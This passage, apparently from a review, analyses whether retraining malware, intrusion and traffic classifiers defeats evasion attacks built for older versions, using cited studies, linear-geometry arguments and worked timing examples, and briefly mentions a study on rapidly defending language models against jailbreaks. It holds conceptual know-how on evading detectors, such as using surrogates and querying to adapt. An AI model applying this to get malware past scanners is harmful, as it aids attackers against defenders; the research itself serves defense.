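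Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested something close to this premise on Magika, a classifier that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to help route attachments to suitable malware scanners, so an attacker who disguised a file's type might avoid the right scanner. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 90% of the time against a known version and 35% of the time against a model trained with different random starting weights and a different data order. The attacker could recover much of that loss by building each attack against several surrogate models at once, and with more surrogates the success rate approached that of a direct attack. The premise therefore held fairly well when the attacker prepared for one version, but much less well when the attacker expected the model to vary.

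To retrain a classifier, an operator has to collect labels, then train, test and deploy the new version. An attacker who already has the tools may only need to run them again, though preparing them can take substantial resources. *NetGuise* (2026) studies disguising network traffic to get it past a censor's classifier. Both sides retrained in turn, and in round 4 the disguised traffic still got through 43.5% of the time, even though the attacker never queried the deployed classifier.

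The argument holds only if retraining adds no new weakness. An update may cause a negative flip, in which the new version misses an input that the old one caught. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) reports that eliminating negative flips was infeasible even between successive passes over the data while training a single model. An attack that failed before an update may therefore work after it, with no further effort from the attacker. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event and checking that existing safeguards still work.

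Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the next version of a classifier, because the inputs they send may end up in its training data. For this reason, *More Is Never Less* (2026) tests malware detectors in two settings. In the first, the attacker targets only the deployed detector, and in the second, the altered files also enter the data used to update it. A detector could do well in the first setting and still get worse with each update in the second.

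### Three ways retraining can help

Retraining may stop an attack for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's knowledge going out of date. There are three mechanisms, and a single update can involve all of them.

First, retraining moves the boundary by accident. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so a new version has a slightly different boundary even if the data stays the same. The drop from 90% to 35% in Nasr and colleagues' experiment came almost entirely from this effect, because the second model had no newer information. This only helps against attacks built for an older version. An attacker who studies the new version will probably find it as easy to evade as the old one.

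Second, retraining replaces outdated knowledge. A detector trained on recent traffic models current benign and malicious flows more accurately, which may close a gap that the attack used. Retraining also improves ordinary recall, and recall under attack rises with it. This can work even if the attacker's knowledge is up to date, but the operator needs recent labels.

The third is to learn the attack itself by including labelled examples of it in the training data. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) did this for jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce harmful content it is supposed to refuse. Their best method used one example of each jailbreak strategy to generate many similar ones. It cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for those strategies and more than 15 for new variants of them.

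What a classifier learns this way may not carry over to attacks that use different methods. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes a malware detector trained against an attacker who had only half of the available techniques for altering files. The attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time with those techniques and 91.3% of the time with all of them.

These mechanisms call for different retraining schedules. Frequent updates help when the mechanism is accidental movement. An operator can replace outdated knowledge only as fast as reliable labels arrive, and can't train the classifier on an attack until someone notices it. An operator who sees an old attack fail after an update can't tell which mechanism was responsible.

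An operator could separate the effects of a new random start, newer data and attacked inputs by training three replacements. The first would use the old data with a new random start, the second would use recent data without the attacked inputs, and the third would use recent data that includes them. Running the old attack against all three would show roughly how much each step adds. Running a newly built attack against each would show how much of the benefit remains once the attacker adapts.

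### A timing example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An attacker studies a classifier just after an update on day 0 and prepares a large set of attacks that all beat this version. The attacker sends an equal number each day from day 2 to day 11 and never rebuilds any. When an update falls on one of these days, it takes effect before that day's attacks arrive. A share *q* of the attacks that still work survives each update, so a share *q*ᵏ of the original set works after *k* updates.

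With retraining every 30 days, no update arrives during the campaign and every attack succeeds. With retraining every 7 days, the attacks on days 2 to 6 meet the original version, and those on days 7 to 11 meet a version that is one update newer. Average success is

(5 × 1 + 5 × *q*) / 10.

With daily retraining, the attacks on day 2 have to survive two updates and those on day 11 have to survive eleven. Average success is

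(*q*² + *q*³ + … + *q*¹¹) / 10.

For *q* = 0.5 the sum in brackets is about 0.50, and for *q* = 0.95 it is about 7.24. Dividing each sum by 10 gives the last row of the table.

| Retraining interval | Average success, *q* = 0.5 | Average success, *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| 7 days | 75% | 97.5% |
| 1 day | about 5% | about 72% |

Retraining more often helps greatly only when the survival rate is low. If half the attacks survive each update, moving from monthly to daily retraining stops 95 of every 100 attacks that would have succeeded, but if 95% survive, it stops only 28. Weekly retraining that defeats half the attacks at each update does about as well as daily retraining that defeats 5%. When the survival rate is high, an operator may therefore gain more from changing what each update does than from updating more often.

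The example favours the attacker, who starts just after an update. If the attacker starts studying the classifier at a random point in the cycle, average success with *q* = 0.5 falls to about 89% for 30-day and 57% for 7-day retraining. It stays at 5% for daily retraining.

### When the survival rate is not constant

The table uses the same *q* for weekly and daily updates, which probably exaggerates the benefit of speed. A daily update adds less new data than a weekly one, so it may move the boundary less. Suppose seven daily updates together undo only as many attacks as one weekly update. If *q* is 0.5 for a weekly update, it is then about 0.906 for a daily one, because 0.906⁷ is about 0.5. Average success under daily retraining rises from 5% to 55%, which is still better than the 75% under weekly retraining but removes most of the advantage of daily updates.

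Attacks also differ in their survival rates. Suppose the rate is 0.05 for half of them and 0.95 for the other half. The first update stops half of all attacks, just as it would if *q* were 0.5 for every attack. But most of the survivors have the 0.95 rate, so later updates stop few of them. Average success under daily retraining is about 36%. A survival rate measured over one update can therefore make later updates look more useful than they are.

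Some evidence from another field suggests that such differences are real. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that, on all eight chemistry datasets tested, disagreement between two trained models was a better predictor of which inputs retraining would flip than one model's own uncertainty. This suggests that some inputs are persistently easier to flip than others. The study did not test attacks, whose inputs may behave differently.

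The effects of updates may also not accumulate. If each version differs from the others only by a fresh random start, the tenth is no further from the original than the first. In Nasr and colleagues' experiment, attacks had a 90% success rate on the first model and 35% on the second. This implies a survival rate of about 39%, assuming that every attack that worked on the second would also have worked on the first. Average success under daily retraining would be 2.5% with a constant *q* of 0.39, but would stay near 39% however often the operator retrained if every new version were just another random draw. In elShehaby and Matrawy's daily-retraining experiment, two of the attacks on the small neural network even did slightly more damage after two updates than after one.

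The survival rate also depends on the attacker's aims and on how the operator updates the classifier. *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that learn ten new classes with each update. Its attack was designed to survive these updates by making altered images resemble the target class, instead of relying only on quirks of the first version of the classifier. On one dataset, the attack's success rate averaged 50% across nine ways of updating, compared with 32% for the next best attack. On a harder dataset, the figures were 30% and 21%.

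The way the classifier was updated made an even larger difference. On the harder dataset, a standard gradient attack averaged 10% success when updates only continued training on the new classes, and 68% with PodNet, a method that trains each version partly to imitate the last. Continued training alone was still a poor defence, because the classifier forgot so much that its ordinary accuracy averaged only 25%, compared with 67% for PodNet. Imitating the old version may also preserve its weaknesses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack averaged only 11% success against iCaRL, another method of the same type.

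### Attacks that need only one success

Average success is a reasonable measure for a spammer, who profits a little from each message that gets through. It is a poor one for an attacker who needs to get a single malicious file onto a network. With daily retraining and *q* = 0.5, a quarter of the prepared attacks still work on day 2. If the attacker sends ten different ones that day and they survive independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

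1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

If the attacker instead sends one a day over the ten days, the chance is about 42%. These figures assume that the attacks are independent. Ten attacks that all rely on the same weakness would survive or fail together, and the chance on day 2 would be only 25%.

Later updates can't undo a successful break-in on day 2. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that, for language models, responding quickly may be inadequate if a single harmful output can cause substantial damage. Responding quickly works better if each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to fix the weakness before the harm adds up.

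Retraining is most effective against an attack that has to keep working. Suppose a thief needs the same disguise to get past the detector every day from day 2 to day 11. With daily retraining, the chance that the disguise survives all eleven updates is 1 in 2,048 if *q* = 0.5 and 57% if *q* = 0.95.

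## Whether an attack built for one version works on the next

The survival rate, which the timing example took as given, depends on whether an update moves the decision boundary near the attacked inputs and whether that move undoes most of the attacks. Two experiments from 2026 had contrasting results. In one, at least three-quarters of the successful attacks on a neural network stopped working after one day's retraining. In the other, attackers who had learned nothing new since their detector's training period still evaded regularly updated detectors about nine times in ten. The geometry of a simple detector helps explain how both results are possible.

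### The geometry of a stale attack

Suppose a detector computes a score w·x + b from the features x, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is a constant. It raises an alert if the score is above zero. If w has length 1, the score is the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary.

The shortest way for the attacker to cross the boundary is to move the input in the direction opposite to w. Moving x a distance e in that direction gives x − e·w and lowers the score by e. The attack evades this version of the classifier if e is larger than the original score.

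The operator then retrains and gets new weights w′, also of length 1, and a new constant b′. Write s for the score that the new version gives to the unaltered input. The altered input scores

w′·(x − e·w) + b′ = s − e (w′·w) = s − e cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the old and new weights. The stale attack therefore evades the new version only if

s < e cos θ.

The table gives the altered input's score on the new version when s = 1. A negative score means that the attack still works.

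| Shift e | θ = 0° | θ = 30° | θ = 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 | −1.17 | −0.25 |

Attacks that barely cross the boundary fail first. The shift of 1.1 stops working after a turn of about 25 degrees, and the shift of 1.5 after about 48 degrees. Retraining is therefore more likely to defeat an attacker who keeps changes small, to preserve a program's function or to avoid notice, than one who can go well past the boundary.

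Retraining can also change s. If the new version scores the unaltered input as less suspicious and s falls from 1 to 0.9, the shift of 1.1 now works despite the 30-degree turn. If s rises to 1.4, the shift of 1.5 no longer works.

The formula also gives a survival rate for a whole set of attacks. Suppose the attacker shifts every input by the same e, and the inputs that beat the old version had scores spread evenly between 0 and e before the shift. If retraining leaves those scores unchanged, the attacks on inputs with scores below e cos θ survive, so the survival rate is cos θ. That is 87% for a turn of 30 degrees and 50% for 60 degrees, so it takes a large turn to halve the number of working attacks in one update. A turn that large is possible when several features carry the same information, because training can then move weight from one to another with little effect on accuracy.

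How well an attack works after several updates depends on the path the weights take. The next table assumes that each version's weights are 30 degrees from those of the version before.

| Updates since the attack | Weights keep turning the same way | Weights turn in a random new direction each time | Versions vary around a fixed centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 87% |
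| 3 | 0% | 65% | 87% |

The middle column is an average for a detector with many features, and it matches the constant survival rate in the timing example. Steady drift would give results closer to the first column, while retraining on unchanged data would give results closer to the last.

### Older work on transfer

Few modern detectors are linear, but a smooth model is roughly linear near any one input, with its gradient there in place of w. Researchers who study transfer ask a very similar question, whether an attack built on one model works on another trained separately. An old version of a classifier is in effect a surrogate for the new one, and usually a good one, since the two share features, structure and often much of their data.

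Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, traced the success of transferred attacks to three factors. One is how closely the two models' gradients align, which is cos θ in the linear case. Another is the size of the target's gradient, or how sharply its output responds to small changes in the input. This factor is fixed in the linear example because w′ has length 1. Training a model to have smaller gradients can make it harder to evade, even when the attacker's knowledge is up to date.

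The remaining factor is how irregular the surrogate is. A complex model's error can rise and fall many times as an input changes, so an attack may settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which such an attack fails even against the same type of classifier trained on a different dataset, which is close to what retraining produces. An attack built on a simpler model, also shown in the diagram, succeeds against both simple and complex targets. Their experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported the theory, and simpler models typically made better surrogates. Attacks built for an old version should therefore last longer against a simple detector than against a complex one.

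An attack can stop just past the decision boundary, or it can use the whole permitted change to make the model as confidently wrong as possible. Attacks of the second kind tend to transfer better, as expected from the linear case.

### Three days of network traffic

elShehaby and Matrawy tested stale attacks on an intrusion detector directly. Their data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which Canada's Communications Security Establishment and the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity created in 2018 by constructing scenarios and collecting the traffic day by day. Besides benign flows, the dataset contains bots, password guessing by brute force, denial of service, infiltration and attacks on databases. Other researchers have found errors in its features and labels. elShehaby and Matrawy agree with them, and they removed extreme values and balanced the classes before training.

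They trained three kinds of model. The ANN is the small neural network described earlier. The CNN, or convolutional neural network, slides small filters along the row of features before classifying it. The SVM, or support vector machine, is linear, so the geometry above applies to it directly.

The attacker copies the gradients of the version in service on Day n and uses them that day and the next two days. The operator retrains the detector daily on a mix of old and new traffic. No altered flows enter the training data, so the detector cannot learn the attack itself. Of the three attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM) take many. Each cell below gives accuracy, then recall.

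| Model and attack | Before attack | Day n | Day n+1 | Day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN, FGSM | 0.997 / 1 | 0.756 / 0.513 | 0.938 / 0.880 | 0.966 / 0.896 |
| ANN, PGD | 0.997 / 1 | 0.750 / 0.501 | 0.946 / 0.896 | 0.929 / 0.861 |
| ANN, BIM | 0.997 / 1 | 0.750 / 0.501 | 0.946 / 0.895 | 0.930 / 0.863 |
| CNN, FGSM | 0.997 / 1 | 0.842 / 0.995 | 0.957 / 0.999 | 0.989 / 0.997 |
| CNN, PGD | 0.997 / 1 | 0.584 / 0.920 | 0.930 / 0.969 | 0.971 / 0.982 |
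| CNN, BIM | 0.997 / 1 | 0.688 / 0.939 | 0.932 / 0.969 | 0.979 / 0.987 |
| SVM, each of the three | 0.998 / 1 | 0.150 / 0 | 0.998 / 1 | 0.998 / 1 |

The ANN results are the best evidence that retraining undoes attacks. FGSM cut the ANN's recall from 1 to 0.513 on Day n, but only to 0.880 on Day n+1. The detector caught practically every malicious flow before the attack, so the attack success rate fell from about 49% to 12%. If every flow that got through on Day n+1 would also have got through on Day n, the survival rate was about 25%. For PGD and BIM it was about 21%.

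After the second update, the success rate of PGD and BIM rose from 10% to about 14% on Day n+2. At a constant survival rate of 21%, it would have fallen to about 2%. This looks more like versions varying around a fixed centre than a detector moving steadily away from the attack, although three versions are too few to tell.

The last entry for FGSM against the ANN contains an error. The paper reports a precision (the share of alerts that are correct) of 0.996 and a recall of 0.896 for that day. These imply an F1 score of about 0.943 and an accuracy of about 0.946, but the paper reports 0.966 for both. A recall of 0.936 would fit the other figures almost exactly, so the printed recall probably has one wrong digit. With either recall, the attack is far weaker than on Day n.

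The CNN's accuracy overstates how well the attacks evaded detection. Under FGSM it fell to 0.842 on Day n, but recall was still 0.995, so almost no malicious flows were missed. Accuracy fell because elShehaby and Matrawy also altered the benign flows. The figures imply that half the test flows were benign and that the CNN raised false alarms on about 31% of them. Under PGD it raised false alarms on about 75% of them, while recall was still 0.920. Most of the CNN's recovery on Day n+1 therefore came from fewer false alarms on altered benign flows.

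The SVM's results are the most striking and the hardest to believe. On Day n, it missed every altered malicious flow. A day later, all four reported measures had returned to their pre-attack values, to three decimal places, under all three attacks. In the linear case, this requires e to exceed the old score of every malicious flow, and e cos θ to fall short of nearly every new score. A very large change in the direction of the weights could do that. But the update trained on much of the same data, and Demontis and colleagues give reason to expect stale attacks to last longest against the simplest model. A fault in how the experiment applied the old attack to the new SVM would produce the same numbers. Reporting the angle between the old and new weights would settle much of this, and for a linear model it takes one line of code to compute.

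elShehaby and Matrawy explain their results by the shift in the weights. As evidence that the boundary moved, they plot it in two dimensions after each retraining. The plots do show a changing boundary, but the survival of an attack depends on how far the boundary turned relative to the direction of that attack, which a two-dimensional picture of a 50-dimensional surface can't show.

They also suggest that if boundaries keep shifting, a carefully built attack becomes about as effective as random noise. For a linear classifier, this is a strong claim. In 50 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14 with the classifier's weights, so noise would have to be about seven times as large as a direct attack to have the same effect. Retraining would have to turn the weights by about 82 degrees to make an attack built for the old version that weak. The experiment doesn't compare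 the attack with random noise.

A more serious gap is that the study has no control. Without a second detector retrained on unchanged data, the results can't separate the effect of new traffic from that of a new random start. The table also doesn't give the retrained versions' recall on unaltered flows, so some of the flows missed on later days might have been missed without an attack. The results cover only three days and one strength for each attack. All the attacks edited features rather than packets, so even the successes on Day n may not be possible with real traffic.

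elShehaby and Matrawy defend the design as a hard test, because it sets the simplest form of retraining against an attacker with full knowledge. That is true on Day n. On the following days the attacker is much less capable, since someone who knew that an update was coming could prepare for it, for instance by overshooting the boundary. The study therefore shows that retraining can stop attackers who don't expect it.

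### Fixed attackers against detectors that learn

*REPLICANT* reports a much longer test, on Android malware. Its attacker is a policy, a program that has learned by trial and error what harmless code to add to a malicious app. Each addition corresponds to real code, and the experiment computes its known effect on the detector's features. The policy learns from 2021 or 2022 data, within the detector's training period, and then stays fixed while the detectors are tested on new apps over three years.

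The black-box attacker learned on a surrogate and sees only whether the target classifies an app as benign or malicious. The white-box attacker learned from the target's own confidence scores.

The study summarises each monthly series with a measure called area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in month k and there are N months, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

with the sum running from k = 1 to N − 1. This is the area under the monthly curve divided by its length, and it is close to a plain average. A-AUT is the mean of the AUTs for the two training periods, so that one unusual year has less influence. The table gives A-AUT in per cent, first for the F1 score on unaltered apps and then for the attack success rate.

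| Detector | F1, unaltered apps | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Hardened once | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Hardened, then updated monthly with altered apps included | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the monthly updates, the operator labels 400 recent apps, chosen because the detector was uncertain about them. The operator hardens a detector through 15 rounds of adversarial training, generating altered malware and adding it to the training data. The last detector gets another round every month, using newly collected malware.

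Ordinary monthly updates nearly doubled the detectors' F1 score on ordinary apps, from 26.7 to 49.8, but reduced black-box attack success by only 5.4 points and white-box success by 1.7. An attacker trained years earlier still got through almost as often as before, and an operator who looked only at the F1 improvement could miss this.

Because AUT is an average over time, these figures don't show whether the attacks were weakening by the end. A success rate that stays at 90% and one that falls steadily from 100% to 80% both have an AUT of 90. The figures do rule out an early collapse. To average 88.5%, the black-box attack would have had to last nearly 32 of the 36 months, even if it had succeeded every time until it stopped working completely.

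The very low success rates against the hardened detectors also apply only to these fixed attackers. In a related test, a white-box policy newly trained against hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time.

### A fixed policy can still get answers

REPLICANT uses an old policy, but it alters each app while querying the current detector. If the detector still flags the app, REPLICANT can add more code and try again, up to 20 times per app in the study's main black-box tests. elShehaby and Matrawy's attacker gets no response from the detector and has only one attempt.

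Another experiment in *REPLICANT* measures how much this matters. The researchers trained the policy on one detector and used it against another in two ways. In one, they took apps the policy had altered to beat the first detector and sent them unchanged to the second. In the other, they let the policy work on the second detector directly, with up to 20 queries per app. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

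| How the two detectors differ | Altered apps sent unchanged | Policy that can query the target |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only, same year | 59.4 | 96.6 |
| Training year | 59.4 | 96.6 |
| Type of classifier | 44.7 | 87.4 |
| Features | 42.5 | 78.8 |
| Type, features and year | 41.3 | 73.0 |

The apps sent unchanged most closely resemble an attack built for an older version. About 40% of them failed against a detector of the same type, with the same features, trained on different apps from the same year. This supports the idea that a new version can break old attacks. Most of the loss disappeared when the attacker could query the detector. Across all the combinations tested, the policy overtook the unchanged apps within about three queries on average.

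The first two rows are identical, so training the detectors in different years added nothing to the effect of training them on different apps. If the same holds for successive versions of one detector, attacks that fail after an update fail mostly because the training sample changed, not because the detector learned about newer malware. The evidence is indirect, because the detectors in each pair were trained independently and in some pairs the attacker's detector was newer than the target.

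### What could reconcile the results

Feedback probably accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. In the linear case, a stale attack fails when e cos θ is smaller than s. An attacker who learns that it failed can keep going in the same direction until e is larger than s/cos θ. If the boundary turns 30 degrees, the shift must be about 15% larger than the minimum for an unturned boundary, and if it turns 60 degrees, twice that minimum. The old direction still lowers the score as long as the angle is below 90 degrees, though it is no longer the best one. An attacker with feedback may therefore need only a few extra changes to get past an update that would stop nearly every fixed attack.

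This favours retraining for an intrusion detector, whose alerts go to the network's managers, but is a reason not to rely on it for a malware scanner that anyone can buy and test files against. The amount an attacker can change also matters. REPLICANT's policy can add harmless code for up to 100 steps, within limits on how much each addition may contain. An attacker limited to small changes may not be able to adapt when the decision boundary turns.

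The updates also differed in size. In elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment, half of the sample for the next version was new, if Day n was the first day and all days contributed equally. The Android dataset holds 224,965 apps from four years, and each detector trained on half of one year's apps. If the years are of similar size, that is about 28,000 apps, so a month's 400 new labels would add only about 1.4%. Over three years, the monthly updates would still add 14,400 apps, about half the original training set, so the small size of each update can't explain the whole result.

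The choice of new training data may also have mattered. If an operator labels the apps that the detector classifies with low confidence, retraining on them moves the decision boundary where ordinary apps are ambiguous. Apps that the policy has altered to look benign could lie in a different region, where the update has little effect.

No experiment here tests the same altered files on successive versions of one detector. Running that test with and without queries would separate these explanations. An operator could easily run the no-query test by keeping a collection of old attacks and trying them on each new version before release.

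### Attacks that fail first and work later

REPLICANT shows that retraining can weaken a detector's protection against evasion attacks. The hardened detectors initially stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but after ordinary monthly updates the same attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average (main table, fourth row).

If an attack ran exactly along the old weights and failed, e was smaller than the old score. Turning the boundary can only weaken that attack, since cos θ is at most 1, so a negative flip of this kind requires the new version to give the unaltered input a lower score. In practice, an attacker who can only add code to an app rarely moves in the ideal direction, so retraining may turn the weights towards the attack as easily as away from it.

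Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured how often updating a model makes inputs newly vulnerable in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*. They count a "robustness negative flip" when, within a fixed limit on how much an input can be changed, they can't find a successful attack against the old model but can find one against the new model. They build the attacks separately for each model, so the measure shows which inputs an update has made vulnerable, not whether a file that failed against the old model would work against the new one.

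Researchers tested seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks. To simulate an update, they replaced one model with another and attacked both on 2,000 images. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable.

In one model update, the share of images the model got wrong under attack fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. About 7.2% of all the images became safe, but 6.3% became vulnerable, so an attacker who had failed on one of those 6.3% could succeed after the update. A user who saw only the overall error rate would have no reason to suspect this.

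An operator can try to prevent negative flips by training the new version to imitate the old one where the old one was right. If the new version learns to do this only on unaltered inputs, it can become much less robust to attack. In the worst case that Angioni and colleagues report, this training reduced ordinary negative flips from 3.27% to 1.12%, but it raised the error rate under attack from 40.65% to 84.05% and made 40.35% of the images newly vulnerable.

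Robustness-congruent adversarial training trains the new version on altered inputs and penalises it for departing from the old version's output where the old version resisted the attack. In eight of ten updates, this gave the lowest total of ordinary and robustness negative flips among the methods compared. But averaged over the ten updates, the share of newly vulnerable images was only 0.18 percentage points lower than with simply swapping the models, and the overall error rate under attack was 0.29 points higher.

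These were image models with different designs, and there was no drift between versions, so the 2% to 6% is not an estimate for a malware detector retrained on next month's files. elShehaby and Matrawy accept that negative flips could also happen with outdated attacks, although they did not measure them. If such flips are common, the survival rate makes retraining look better than it is, because it includes the attacks that an update stops but not those it lets in.

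### Versions made to differ

Ordinary retraining doesn't control how much a new version differs from the last. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) studied an owner who needs that control because attackers have broken into a server and stolen the model. They warn that even collecting new data and training from scratch may not be enough, since attacks built for one model often work on another trained for the same task. Collecting new data is also impractical for some tasks. One set of about 10,000 skin lesion images took 20 years to assemble.

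The Neo system trains each version on the original data plus a different, secret set of artificial data, so the decision boundary differs slightly between versions. When a version leaks, the owner replaces it and uses the leaked copy to build a filter. An attack optimised on the leaked version fits that version unusually well, so the filter flags inputs whose loss, a measure of the model's error, differs too much between the old and new versions.

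The linear case shows why this can catch attacks that survive an update. If both versions give the unaltered input a score of 1, the shift of 1.5 with a turn of 30 degrees gives the altered input a score of −0.50 on the old version and −0.30 on the new one. Both versions accept it, but the gap of 0.20 suggests that it was built for the old version. With a turn of only 10 degrees, the gap shrinks to about 0.02. An update that barely moves the boundary leaves the attack working and makes it hard to recognise, which is why Neo builds in a difference between versions.

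Shan and colleagues measure success by how many breaches the owner can recover from before attacks built on the leaked versions work again. In tests on face recognition, object recognition and cancer images, their defense, Neo, recovered from 7 to 10 breaches. Attacks designed to defeat Neo typically lowered that number by less than one. Earlier methods that train several models not to share weaknesses, adapted to the same task, averaged less than one recovery. Detecting attacks built on a leaked version therefore worked much better than trying to make them fail on the next version.

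The attackers in these tests had full access to every leaked version and a tenth of the training data, but could make only limited queries to the current version. Neo checks every input against every leaked version, which is manageable after a few break-ins. But if a detector is retrained daily and an attacker obtains each version, the 7 to 10 recoveries Neo achieved would cover little more than a week.

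## How attack success changes as a model ages

A classifier that nobody updates gives attackers a fixed target. It also becomes less accurate as the data drifts, even on inputs that weren't designed to evade it. These two problems are easy to confuse in test results because both let malicious inputs through. Retraining may correct for drift but do little against evasion. In *REPLICANT*, for example, monthly updates nearly doubled the detectors' F1 score but barely hindered a fixed attacker.

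### What retraining does for accuracy

Berruz Chungata and colleagues measured the effect of drift without any attack. They took the five largest malware families in KronoDroid, a public collection of dated Android apps, and trained classifiers to tell one family from another. Each task paired a family that changed over time with one that was held fixed, and using every ordered pair gave 20 tasks. They ran each task with four types of model and five retraining schedules, for a total of 400 experiments.

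They sorted the changing family's files by date and split them into batches of 50, with 30 files for training and 20 for testing. Under one schedule, they trained a model on the first batch and never updated it. Under the periodic schedule, they trained a new model on every batch. Under the other three, they trained a new model only when a drift detector signaled drift. One detector measured the ratio of unusual files to ordinary ones, another grouped the files into clusters and measured how well separated the clusters were, and the third ran a statistical test on whether two successive batches came from the same distribution.

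The table gives average results for a small neural network, the most accurate of the four models under periodic retraining. The retraining counts are estimates based on the number of batches and the reported savings of about 65%, 58% and 69%.

| Schedule | Accuracy | Retrainings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 82.5% | 0 |
| Every batch | 96.7% | about 91 |
| Signal from unusual files | 94.9% | about 32 |
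| Signal from clusters | 94.8% | about 38 |
| Signal from statistical test | 93.8% | about 28 |

Using the first drift signal to decide when to retrain recovered 87% of the accuracy gain from periodic retraining with about a third of the retrainings. But each version stays in service about three times as long on average, which gives an attacker more time to use an attack built for that version.

The 82.5% accuracy probably overstates how well the static classifier performed. Half of every test set was the same 20 files from the comparison family, which never changed. If the classifier got all of those right, it recognised only about 65% of the files from the family that did change.

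The measured gain from retraining may be overstated, though. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose each model's settings by trying up to 100 combinations on its test files. They tuned the periodic schedule's settings to every batch's test files but the static classifier's only to the first batch's, so some of the 14-point gap would appear even without drift. They call the results an upper bound and argue that the comparison is fair because they tuned the models in the same way under every schedule. The experiments also had no label delay, and they included no benign apps, so they can't show how retraining affects false alarms.

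### Two reasons for a miss

Suppose an operator tests a new detector on 1,000 malicious files and then on 1,000 more three years later, each time with and without an attack. The invented counts below show two possible results of the later test.

| | New detector | Three years later, case A | Three years later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed without any attack | 50 | 350 | 350 |
| Missed only when altered | 190 | 130 | 260 |
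| Caught even when altered | 760 | 520 | 390 |
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |

In case A, recall under attack falls from 76% to 52%, but the attack is no more effective than before. It still succeeds on one in five of the files that the detector would otherwise catch, and because there are now fewer such files, it adds fewer misses. In case B, the detector misses more files without an attack and has also become easier to attack.

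Write R for recall on unaltered files and A for the attack success rate, with a subscript 0 for the new detector and 1 for the old one. If altering a file never turns a miss into a catch, recall under attack is R(1 − A), and its fall over the three years is

R₀(1 − A₀) − R₁(1 − A₁) = (R₀ − R₁)(1 − A₀) + R₁(A₁ − A₀).

The first term, 24 percentage points in case B, is the loss from drift at the old attack success rate. The second, 13 percentage points in case B, is the loss from the detector becoming easier to attack.

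Drift can also change the attack success rate. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* suggests that drift may move inputs closer to the decision boundary, so that a smaller change is enough to cross it. Suppose a detector flags files that score above 0, malicious files have scores spread evenly between 0 and 4, and an attack lowers any score by 1. The attack succeeds against 25% of the malicious files. If drift then lowers every score by 1, the detector misses 25% of them without any attack. The rest score between 0 and 3, so the attack now succeeds against 33% of the files that the detector would still catch.

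Drift can also lower recall without changing the attack success rate. If a quarter of the files now come from a new family that the detector can't recognise at all, and the rest are unchanged, recall falls by the same quarter but the attack success rate stays at 25%. A fall in recall therefore doesn't show whether the detector has become easier to attack.

### Android apps from 2008 to 2020

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tested this on both benign apps and malware from KronoDroid. The researchers sorted the apps by the year of their last update, from 2008 to 2020. One set had about 64,000 apps run on emulators (programs that imitate a phone), and the other had about 78,000 run on real phones. Each app had 166 static features, which record the permissions it requests and the system messages it handles, and 288 dynamic features, which count the system calls it made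 while running.

They trained seven types of model: two built from decision trees, one that compares an app with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and four neural networks. There were three main protocols:

- **Same-year:** train and test on different apps from one year, which gives the baseline.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on later years without updating.
- **Expanding-window:** train on all the years so far and test on later data.

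An expanding window provides more training data as well as newer data, so the researchers added two controls. The size-matched control trains on a sample from all the years so far, capped at the size of one year's training set. The recent-window control trains only on the last three years.

Without any attack, accuracy fell as the gap between training and testing grew, most of all for models trained on data from 2008 to 2011. The tree-based models were among the most stable.

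The researchers trained a simple linear surrogate on each training set, used it to create altered apps, and tested those apps on the seven models. In the main attack, a one-step gradient method called FGSM, they tried to change up to nine static features, and on average four or five of the changes had an effect. Against models that were never updated, FGSM succeeded 22.2% of the time on static features in the emulator data and 18.2% in the phone data. On dynamic features, it succeeded 0.3% and 0.2% of the time, respectively.

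The low attack success rates on dynamic features are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack changed only about five of the 288 counts, each by at most one. An app can make thousands of system calls in one run, so these changes are tiny, and a real attacker could make many more.

### Why the SPSA zeros show nothing

The second attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), estimates a gradient instead of calculating it. At each of 50 steps, it changes many features at once in random directions and compares the surrogate's outputs to estimate which direction to move in. Its success rate against never-updated models was zero for both kinds of feature and both sets of apps.

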